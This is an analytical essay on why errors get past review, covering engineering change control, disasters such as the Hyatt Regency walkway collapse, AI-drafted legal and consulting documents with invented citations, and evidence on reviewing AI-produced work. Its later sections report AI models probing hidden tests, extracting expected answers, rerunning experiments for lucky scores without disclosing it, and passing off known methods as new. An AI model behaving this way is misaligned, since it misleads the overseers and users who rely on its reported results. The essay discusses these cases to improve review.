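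For a Class II change, the government's local representative typically confirms only that the label is right, and the contractor can then proceed. So if a contractor wrongly calls a change minor and the representative agrees, nobody outside the firm has to examine the design. By 2001 the government in many cases let contractors confirm the label themselves. Contractors have some reason to prefer the minor label, since it lets them start without waiting for a board and a new contract.

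An engineer who looks only at the circuit card sees the same size, connections and function, and may reasonably call the change minor. The change is Class I because of the test equipment, which belongs to someone else and may be in another building. *MIL-HDBK-61A* warns that misclassifying such a change can cause serious problems in using and supporting the equipment, as well as extra cost to the government.

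In the current Air Force process, officials classify a change when the request arrives and again when they have the formal proposal. The configuration manager, the responsible technical authority (the chief engineer or a delegate), the programme manager and the person monitoring implementation then have to agree on the classification. This should catch more mistakes than having one person classify the change, although all four work on the same programme and may share its assumptions. Meta's risk scores for code changes are an attempt to automate part of this judgement.

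### A slightly heavier disc

The FDA gives the example of a change to a medical ventilator that looked minor. Moisture in the breathing circuit was making a valve stick, and the manufacturer solved this by making the disc inside slightly heavier. Because the change was small, the manufacturer did minimal testing to verify it. Once the revised valves entered production, significant numbers failed because the heavier disc had more inertia, which caused the cage around it to separate. This failure was more serious than the original sticking and led to a safety recall.

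The manufacturer had changed the disc, but the cage broke. A reviewer who compared the old and new drawings of the disc would have found a small, deliberate and correct change, and a test would have shown that the valve no longer stuck. To find the fault, someone had to ask what else the disc's weight affected, or run the valve for long enough under realistic conditions. A ventilator delivering 15 breaths a minute completes 21,600 breaths a day, so a brief test covers very little of a valve's working life.

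The wording of the criteria could have made a difference here. The Space and Missile Systems Center's list includes "weight, balance, moment of inertia", so even a slight increase in the disc's weight would have been a major change. A definition based on "little or no significant impact" requires someone to foresee the impact, and the manufacturer had not foreseen it. Weight is a more dependable criterion than significance because anyone can weigh a disc before testing it.

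Almost any physical alteration changes the weight of something, so a board that receives every change on a list of this kind will have less time for each. The board might also overlook the cage even if the change is labeled Class I. The FDA refers to "numerous cases" in which innocuous-looking late changes had disastrous results, but it doesn't count them or the small changes that caused no trouble. It is therefore unclear how often labeling a change as minor goes wrong, as it did with the valve.

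### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City fell, killing 113 people and injuring 186. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the collapse to the connections between steel beams and the rods that held them up. The original connection was too weak, and a change to the rods during construction had roughly doubled the load on it.

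The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, continuous rods ran from the roof framing through the beams of both walkways. A nut and washer under each beam held it in place, so each connection carried the load of one walkway. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other hanging from that beam to hold up the second-floor walkway. The nut under the fourth-floor beam now had to support both walkways.

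The two designs are like two ways for two people to hang from a rope. If both grip the rope, each holds their own weight. If the lower person hangs from the upper person's ankles instead, the upper person's hands must hold the weight of both. The rope carries the same total weight either way, as did the upper rods in the hotel, so a reviewer who checked only whether those rods could carry the total load would have found no difference between the two designs.

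The investigators compared the walkway connections with the load that a connection designed to the Kansas City Building Code should have withstood. The heaviest load on any fourth-floor connection that evening was only 31% of that figure, yet the connection failed. The original arrangement would have withstood about 60% of it, which was well short of the code but enough to hold the walkways up that night. As built, the walkways could barely support their own weight from the day of construction. The two walkways weighed 142,000 pounds, according to the appeal court opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988). The National Bureau of Standards estimated that 63 people were on them, who at 160 pounds each added only about 7% to the weight.

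Everyone involved had an opportunity to review the change. The city's building office had approved the original plans, and the architectural drawing issued for construction in August 1978 showed the continuous rods. In January and February 1979, the fabricator prepared its own *shop drawings*, which give the details needed to make and assemble the steel. These showed the divided rods and carried the review stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. The finished steelwork generally matched the shop drawings, so an inspector comparing the two would not have found the mistake, which was already in the drawings.

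Two sets of approved drawings therefore showed different ways of hanging the walkways. Shop drawings normally fill in the details of an approved design, and a reviewer's stamp usually means that they conform to the design concept, not that someone has recalculated the loads. The structural engineers received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979 and returned them stamped ten days later. A change submitted among routine details is likely to get only routine review. The new rods would have been a major change under any of the three military definitions, but a reviewer has to notice a change before classifying it.

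It is less certain what the engineers and the fabricator said to each other. The engineering firm WJE writes in its company history that someone approved the change by phone and that nobody analysed or tested it, but the people involved disputed the phone calls. The investigators wanted the original design calculations and any change orders for the walkways, but the mayor's office tried and failed to get them. A formal change order would have recorded who approved the new rods and why.

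Later checks did not reveal the problem either. According to a report on an inspection of bolted connections in August 1979, the hanging walkways were inaccessible. An October entry in the architect's log records that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting connections in the lobby. The entry has no explanation of the comment, so it is impossible to tell whether the team had noticed the rods.

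### Finding what a change will affect

The changes to the circuit card, the disc and the rods all had their most important effects on something else. Engineers keep several kinds of records to help trace such effects. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a contractor's release records should let engineers look up every larger assembly that contains a given part and the serial numbers of the units in which it is installed. If several programmes use the same item, the class assigned to a change takes into account its effects on all of them.

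Engineers also document *interfaces*, the boundaries where two items must work together, such as a 115-volt plug and its socket. Anyone redesigning the plug must keep the properties it shares with the socket or arrange a matching change to the socket. When different contractors develop the two items, a joint working group agrees on the interface document, and any change that affects the interface goes back to the group. One company's change proposal can therefore require a second proposal from another company, and the effects of the second change also need checking.

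These records work best for connections that someone has already written down. They should lead from the circuit card to its test equipment if someone listed the equipment as an interface. They would show that the ventilator's disc sits inside a cage, but not that a slightly heavier disc would break it. At the Hyatt Regency, the drawings showed the rods and beams together, so the affected part was easy to find, but someone needed to recalculate the load. Doing so for the fourth-floor connection would have shown that the load had doubled. Comparing the result with the building code would also have shown that the original connection was too weak.

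## Where do errors slip through between drafting and release?

Making the final review stricter is a common response to an embarrassing mistake, but it helps only if the error went through that review and somebody could have seen it there. An error can bypass the final review or be undetectable to its reviewers in at least six ways. Each has at least one documented case, though we can't tell from single cases which is the most common.

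### A draft goes out without its review

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions that their staff had prepared with generative AI. The decisions misquoted state law, named people who weren't involved in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked both judges to explain, and they replied in October.

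Mississippi judge Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order from public case documents. In New Jersey, according to Neals (2025), a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a securities case. The judge had banned this in chambers, and the intern's law school had also banned it.

In both chambers, every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, before anyone *dockets* it (enters it in the court's public record). Both judges wrote that someone had docketed an early draft by mistake, before it had gone through this review. Lawyers in the two cases later noticed the errors. The Mississippi court replaced its order after three days, but the New Jersey opinion stood for just over three weeks before defence lawyers wrote to the judge.

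The drafts skipped the review, so we cannot tell from these errors how well it works, and a stricter review would not have stopped them. Yet most of the changes the judges made afterwards were to the review itself or the use of AI. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Neals issued a written version of the ban on generative AI and strengthened the chambers' review.

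The printed cases may help in a way the other changes do not, because a decision that arrives without them is plainly unfinished. Similarly, a machinist who sees X3 on a drawing knows not to cut metal. The written ban is clearer than the old spoken one, but the intern had already ignored two policies.

Neither letter explains how the wrong file reached the docket or describes a new check at that point. The most direct control would be to let staff post only the exact file that the judge has approved. That would take much less time than another round of review.

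### A review takes place and misses the errors

Reviewers can also miss errors in work they examine. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte on the rules and software the department uses to penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Fortune (2025) reports that the document, which cost about US$290,000, cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to the errors.

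In a September letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said its team finished the analysis and then used AI for two publishing tasks, shortening an existing summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. By Deloitte's account, staff reviewed the results before using them and corrected some errors but missed others.

Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive apologised on the firm's behalf and gave a different impression, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This could mean that someone skipped a step or that people did the steps badly, and it is unclear from the two letters which happened. If the first letter is right, people at Deloitte checked the AI's output and still let invented sources through. Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations.

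The client had looked at the footnotes too. In an email sent three days before the final version, an official listed twelve formatting problems, nine with broken web links and three with page numbers (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The official's timetable gave Deloitte one day to deal with edits and formatting and to remove the word DRAFT from the pages.

Testing links could not have exposed the worst errors. The report cited two non-existent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them six times, and neither reference had a link. After a journalist asked about them, the department looked up each reference and marked dozens for review. Many problems were small, such as a wrong year or a misspelled name, but officials could not find some of the sources.

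Looking up every source is tedious but needs little expertise, and it would have been a sensible final check for Deloitte. Other organisations probably need one too. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* which found that 2.6% of academic papers published in 2025 had at least one potentially hallucinated citation, up from 0.3% in 2024. Most of those papers had presumably been through peer review. Experiments on reviewers' attention help to explain why people overlook such errors, but the right remedy here is a stricter final check before release.

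### The plan is wrong and the last check follows it

Reviewers who compare finished work only with its plan will approve work that faithfully follows a bad plan. The FDA says manufacturers often mistakenly specify laboratory conditions for devices that people will use at home. Homes can be far more humid than a laboratory, and in many climates they get hotter than 40 °C. A device could pass every test in such a specification and still fail at home, and repeating the tests more carefully would not reveal the problem.

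In another FDA example, the marketing department of a small manufacturer showed a new design to several surgeons on its advisory board, who all thought it was terrific. The manufacturer then invited two experienced operating-room nurses to the final design review. Surgeons might be the customers, but nurses would be the main users, and nobody had consulted any before that review. The nurses disliked some features, and after more market research the manufacturer changed the design, late and at some expense.

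The x-ray machine that needed a back-up timer is a similar case. Its design mistakenly relied on software alone to limit a patient's exposure. Testing the software against its specification might have found nothing wrong, but a risk analysis revealed the danger.

Both manufacturers found the problem before release because somebody looked beyond the plan. The nurses considered how they would use the device, and the risk analysts considered how the machine could hurt someone. A final review before release can therefore stop a premise error if it includes users or a fresh risk analysis, but correcting the error that late may be expensive.

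It is better to involve those people when the requirements are approved. They also have to be the right people, because the surgeons had seen the design early and liked it. Early review by the wrong experts can even make a bad plan harder to question, since everyone can point to their approval. For the flood report, the river authority needs at least one reviewer who will ask how long the embankment is meant to stand, even if the plan doesn't mention it.

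### Something required is missing

A reviewer can check every sentence in a document and not notice that a necessary one is missing. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, describes a case involving AI. During an inspection in October 2025, the firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records.

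The firm had distributed its drugs without process validation, which checks that a factory can consistently make good units. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it.

It is hard to know how much AI is to blame for this. The investigator also found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes, and its quality staff had not made sure that anyone reviewed the production records before release. It was also selling unapproved treatments for shingles and genital herpes. A firm with problems this basic might well have skipped validation even without AI, and it had an obvious reason to blame the software. Still, its explanation is at least plausible, because someone who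 does not know about a step will not notice its absence from procedures that otherwise look complete.

If the firm resumes production, the FDA requires an authorised person from the firm's quality unit to review and clear whatever an AI agent produces for this purpose. This review should catch many mistakes in what the agent has written, such as a wrong limit in a specification. But it would catch a missing requirement only if the reviewer already knew about the requirement, and the firm said it did not know.

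A list of what the work must contain is more dependable than the reviewer's memory. The FDA's guidance for device makers describes the *traceability matrix*, a table that lists each requirement beside a reference to the part of the design that satisfies it. An empty cell means something is missing. Engineers can also build the table in reverse, starting from each feature of the design and looking for the requirement behind it. This reveals hidden assumptions, some of which turn out to be requirements that nobody had written down.

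The list has to come from outside the work under review. If the same agent had drawn up Purolea's list of legal duties, it would probably have left out process validation too, and every row of the table would have been full. A drug manufacturer can start from the regulations or ask someone who has been through an inspection.

Reviewers should also open the documents that the work cites. In one FDA example, a device maker claimed to comply with an industry standard on shock and vibration. A reviewer read the standard and found that it had instructions for running the test but no criteria for passing it, so the claim meant almost nothing until the device maker set its own limits.

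### Others begin to rely on a draft

Light review of drafts is safe only while nobody relies on them, but readers often have reason to. Suppose the river authority's purchasing officer sees a height for the embankment in the agent's draft and orders enough stone to build it. The final review corrects the height a week later, but by then the authority has paid for the wrong amount of stone.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and invited comments until 10 June, according to law firm Fasken's article *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft after 16 days because its reference list contained fictitious sources. In Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), Malatsi says AI-generated citations are the most plausible explanation.

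The policy was only a draft, but it was out for public consultation, so people were being asked to spend time reading it and responding to its arguments. Anyone who began a response in those 16 days was working from a document with invented evidence. It is not clear that anybody acted on the false sources or was harmed by them.

The two American judges both removed their faulty decisions from public view, partly so that people, including those representing themselves, would not cite them in later cases. But withdrawing a decision does not remove every copy, and the Mississippi order is still attached to a later motion as an exhibit.

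A final review comes too late to protect people who have already used a draft. An organisation can instead base how strictly it checks a draft on who is about to use it. A version that stays with its makers may need almost no checking, but before a draft goes to the public, somebody should check whatever readers will take on trust, including whether the sources exist. A notice like the one US agencies must attach to drafts also helps, although a purchasing officer with a deadline may ignore it. Keeping a record of who has received the draft lets its makers warn those people if it turns out to be wrong.

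Sometimes people have to start early, as device makers do with components that take a long time to make. Likewise, if the river authority needed to order materials for the foundations before the rest of the report was ready, it could have someone check the foundations section strictly.

### The work changes after approval

A reviewer's approval covers only the version they saw. The ventilator's heavier disc and the Hyatt Regency's divided rods were both changes to approved designs, and nobody did the analysis that would have exposed the danger of either change.

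Editing can have the same effect on a document. Deloitte's team had finished its analysis before it used AI for citations and formatting. That step should have affected only the presentation, but it changed the content. The published report attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. According to a journalist's query in the emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the order contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. The case may not fit this route exactly, because it is unclear whether anyone had formally approved the text before the team used AI.

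Comparing the text before and after the AI edits would have been an easy check. Formatting a list of sources should not change their authors, titles or years, and shortening a summary should not add a quotation. A simple program can flag such changes, and no subject expertise is needed. This check works only if the original text was correct, as Deloitte's explanation implies it was.

Corrections need checking too, and the FDA warns that hasty fixes late in development often create new problems. Deloitte sent the employment department a table of corrected references on the day the department asked about them. The report had cited a non-existent book six times, with different page ranges, and Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same real chapter. Readers could now find the source, but someone still had to check that it supported each of the six passages.

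Deloitte's chief risk officer later directed a fuller independent review, and the firm delivered a corrected report on 26 September. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another corrected version replaced that report on 3 February 2026. It is unclear from the page whether the new corrections addressed old errors or ones that the earlier fixes had introduced.

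A strict final review can catch changes made before it, especially if reviewers receive a marked-up comparison with the last approved version. To prevent unreviewed changes afterwards, the organisation has to lock the approved file and send even small corrections back for approval. Approving a one-word correction need not take long, but someone other than its author should confirm that nothing else changed.

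### Each reviewer assumes that another has checked

Two reviews can be worse than one if each reviewer relaxes because of the other. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and one careful reviewer misses 25 of them. If a second reviewer works just as carefully and independently, only about 6 should escape. But if each relies on the other and catches only 40% of the errors they see, 36 will escape. In this example, adding the second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than half of the errors they see.

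Purolea is an example of misplaced reliance on somebody else's check. According to the FDA, the company accepted its suppliers' certificates for ingredients without adequately testing the ingredients itself or establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Some of the ingredients were at high risk of a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. The regulations allow manufacturers to rely partly on suppliers' results, but manufacturers must test the identity of each ingredient themselves and periodically confirm that the supplier's analyses are reliable.

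Deloitte and its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, may likewise have relied on each other to catch errors in the Deloitte report. In a letter that September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) said it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance", which may be why its own check of the footnotes went little further than links and page numbers. Deloitte knew that the department would comment on the draft before publication. Neither has said that it relied on the other, so this is only an inference from how little each check caught.

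The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had not told it that AI was also being used for the citations. Knowing this might have made the department more careful, because people cannot easily judge which parts of a document need checking if they do not know how it was made. The department asked for the final payment of A$97,587 back, partly because Deloitte had not told it.

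Adding another signature to the final review may therefore do little, or even make things worse. The Hyatt Regency shop drawings carried three firms' review stamps. Giving each check to a named person and recording what that person did, such as "opened all 141 footnotes and found each source", is more useful because "reviewed" could mean almost anything. The same applies to checks done by software. Both American judges noted that their citation-checking tools include AI and that law clerks have to verify the tools' work.

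### What a stricter last gate would change

A stricter review can have the same people do the same check more carefully, or it can bring in other people and other evidence. More careful reading helps most with errors that are visible on the page, like Deloitte's invented books. Errors that slip through in other ways mostly need a different kind of check, or a control somewhere else.

| How the error gets through | Same final review, done more carefully | Final review with other people or evidence |
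|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss a visible error | Helps | Helps, especially if someone looks up every source |
| A draft goes out without review | No effect | No effect, unless release requires the reviewer's approval |
| The plan is wrong | Little effect | Can find the error, but late |
| Something required is missing | Little effect | Can find the gap if the reviewer has an outside list |
| Others rely on a draft | No effect | No effect, because they act before the review |
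| The work changes after approval | No effect on changes made after the review | No effect, unless changes go back for approval |
| Each reviewer assumes another has checked | Helps if nobody leaves the work to others | Helps if each check has a named person |

Two of these routes can be controlled with very little of a reviewer's time. A lock on release would have stopped both court drafts, and the river authority could prevent the premature order of stone by denying the purchasing officer access to unfinished figures. Catching a wrong plan takes more effort, because someone with the right experience has to study it before the agent starts work.

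## What do reviewers miss when an AI did the work?

Careful human reading can find most of the errors in a piece of work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a formal inspection method Michael Fagan described in 1976 caught up to 80% of code errors before testing began. A trained moderator led a small team through the code with a written checklist, and someone verified every correction before the work moved on. Votta later found that reviewers spotted most defects while reading alone before the meeting, which is encouraging for people who review alone. But most software teams have since replaced these inspections with quicker methods. Several things lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, and AI-produced work tends to have all of them.

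### Rare errors, trusted machines and large changes

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, apparently because they gave up each search sooner after seeing so many pictures without a tool.

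Suppose a reviewer at the river authority reads 1,000 figures in an agent's drafts. If 500 are wrong and she misses 7% of them, 35 errors remain. If a better agent gets only 10 wrong and she misses 30% of them, 3 remain. The better agent is still safer, but it would be wrong to assume that she still catches 93% of errors. Searching a picture isn't much like reading a report, so the real percentages could be quite different.

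People also tend to accept what a machine tells them, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no software. If 20% of clinicians would have got a case wrong unaided, about 25% would get it wrong after wrong advice. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that software developers over-rely on AI output too.

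How well reviewers detect defects also depends on a change's size, its spread across files and its presentation, according to earlier research cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't necessarily count against AI, because studies disagree on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's. A team can also tell an agent to submit its work in small pieces.

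### How closely people check AI-written code

Agarwal and colleagues studied the full history of pull requests in a set of public GitHub projects that use agents. Teams merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even per line of code. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% of people's.

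Whether that developer is an independent reviewer is debatable. She didn't write the code, but she chose the task and probably wants it finished. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if she counts as independent, and less if she counts as the author.

Some neglect of agents' code seems to have been temporary. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same share as for people's pull requests. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true if more pull requests get a review but each review becomes more casual.

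When people did review AI-generated code, they went through 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code, according to Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, which Rahman and colleagues cite. The extra rounds might mean that the code was worse or harder to follow, or that reviewers were warier of it.

AI can also help the human reviewer. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and suspect that the assistance draws attention towards the easier problems. Still, the reviewers found more problems overall, and on this evidence the assistance did not make them miss serious ones they would otherwise have found.

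None of these figures is a catch rate. To calculate one, researchers have to know how many errors the code contained, for instance by planting them. Records of real projects include only the errors that somebody noticed.

### What differs from checking a colleague's work

A tidy layout, complete tests and a clear explanation take a person effort, so reviewers could once treat them as a fair sign that the author had been careful. An agent produces them whether or not the underlying work is sound. Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the work left to reviewers when generated code comes without its reasons, its evidence or a person who will answer for it.

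*IdeaTaste* (2026) has some direct evidence that polish misleads reviewers. Six AI models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers published in 2026. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which was which, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. A reviewer who judged by presentation would therefore have overrated the proposals. The comparison was demanding, because the human ideas had already led to finished papers.

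A colleague can also explain a choice, and usually knows things that aren't on the page, such as what else they tried. An agent may not have this extra knowledge. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had agents based on six models design small experiments and forecast whether each would succeed. The forecasts were better than guessing from the overall success rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model given only the original research paper and the registered plans.

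If a reviewer asks the agent why it chose a particular statistical method for the flood report, it may give an answer that any copy of the model could have composed from the draft. The agent's reasons would be more useful if it recorded them when it made the choice, before anyone challenged it.

The agent may also have aimed to pass the check rather than do the task. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles long software tasks. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the rate may be different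 in ordinary work.

A colleague could cheat in the same way, but most reviewers don't expect it or look for it. With an agent, a passed test is good evidence only if the agent could not have seen the test or tampered with it. AI graders may have a similar weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

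### Two research papers that experts rejected

Research is hard to review because nobody has an answer key. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got round this by giving the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

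The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, the first scoring 2 and the second 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the first, wrote that its "experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand". In the second, the agent tried a handful of signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, likened this to a "proof by example".

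Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The first agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but after quick positive results from one, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. The second considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. A reviewer would have been right to approve either plan at the start, but doing so would have made little difference.

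Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents rush like this in trial runs. To prevent it, they barred an agent from writing its paper for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough. The rule didn't work, perhaps because an agent could settle on one idea long before it started writing, and because another AI could waive the wait.

The faults became visible well before the end. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and the first agent's paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first review. The agent then ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The second agent's paper went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a "weak reject" every time. Both agents had more than half of their model budget left, but neither started again. They narrowed their claims and added caveats until the papers were honest but of little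 interest.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them to write up a failure. But a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in much the same ways.

### Write-ups that overstated the results

In the other study, the write-ups themselves were misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

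When their ideas didn't work, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckier scores. Scores vary by chance, so if the typical variation between runs is one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average beat the ordinary result by about 1.5 points, even if the method does nothing. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for some of the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

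This kind of error is hard to find by checking the finished work, because each reported score is real. A reviewer who retested the same trained model could get the same score. To find the error, they would have to train the model again from scratch or ask how many runs there had been. Similarly, the agent on the flood report could fit the river data in eight ways, report only the fit that gave the cheapest embankment, and make no arithmetic errors.

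The write-ups also presented old ideas as new. Both models described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the work behind them. Epoch AI noticed because it read the transcripts, in which the models' reasoning showed where the methods came from. The newer GPT-6 Astra did the same in a later run. It had probably seen the human method in training. It searched the code for the method's name, then submitted a partial copy without mentioning the source.

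| Fault | When it arose | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping alternatives too soon (Kirgis and colleagues) | In the first 5 to 14 hours of six days | In the agent's log, compared with its plan |
| Hand-picked or artificial data (Kirgis and colleagues) | While designing the experiments | In the drafts |
| Repeating runs to get a lucky score (Owen and Bye) | During the experiments, after progress had stalled | In the transcripts, but barely or not at all in the write-up |
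| Presenting old methods as new (Owen and Bye) | When choosing the method and again when writing up | In the transcripts or the earlier literature |

The two studies reached different conclusions about how honest agents are. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies, and in theirs it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a better score, which an agent can get by luck, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper, which can report a negative result. If so, reviewers should be most suspicious when the agent's task is to improve a score.

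Models have improved since these tests, but their work still needs review. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

### What AI reviewers catch

The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues together raised many of the points that the human experts later made. One was a copy of the agent that could see only the finished paper and a conference's review form, and the others were outside tools. Africa complained that the personality traits in the experiments "appear hand-picked", but an AI review had already called them "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". The AI reviews were also available while the work could still change, but the experts' reviews were not.

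AI checking also kept false results out of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues found five occasions on which a helper agent invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five. That is a good result for a check that took no human time, but five cases give only a rough idea of how reliable the check is. A checker that catches only 55% of such errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching five in a row.

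The AI reviewers were bad at ranking problems. They listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The reviewers also differed in severity. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its recommendation and cited it in their final reports. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, but they mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

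The study can't show how often the AI reviewers raise false alarms, since both papers deserved to fail and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. False alarms can outnumber real finds when errors are rare. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of errors but wrongly flags 5% of correct figures. In a report with 1,000 figures, of which 10 are wrong, it will flag 8 errors and about 50 correct figures. The person who checks these roughly 58 flags is again searching for something uncommon, and may start dismissing the warnings.

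### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second reviewer adds little if it misses what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing independently among three equally tempting wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The overlap was greater among larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

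The models were answering test questions, so the figure for reviewing drafts could be higher or lower. Still, the test result suggests that a rival company's model is a somewhat more independent reviewer than a copy of the same model, but less independent than a person who works from different sources.

Two AI reviewers can also disagree more than expected. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), AI judges decided whether an answer refused a request or included a warning, which seems easy to recognise. The researchers had predicted that any two judges would agree on at least 85% of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77%. If each answer has one correct label, at least one of the two was wrong on each of the other 23%. Both could also be wrong on answers where they agreed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

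An organisation short of reviewers could therefore have people review the items on which two models disagree, as long as someone also checks a sample of those on which the models agree.

### Judging a proposal before the work begins

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones before anyone starts work on them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, the model being tested has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

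The best model, Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck typically moves the score about five points either way, so 60% is not far outside what a guesser might get. Almost every other model scored closer to 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%, although both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

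There are reasons not to dismiss the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each one answered it. The researchers could also talk to one another and change their minds, while the models had to choose immediately. The proposal counted as correct was the one researchers preferred, which may not be the one that would have worked.

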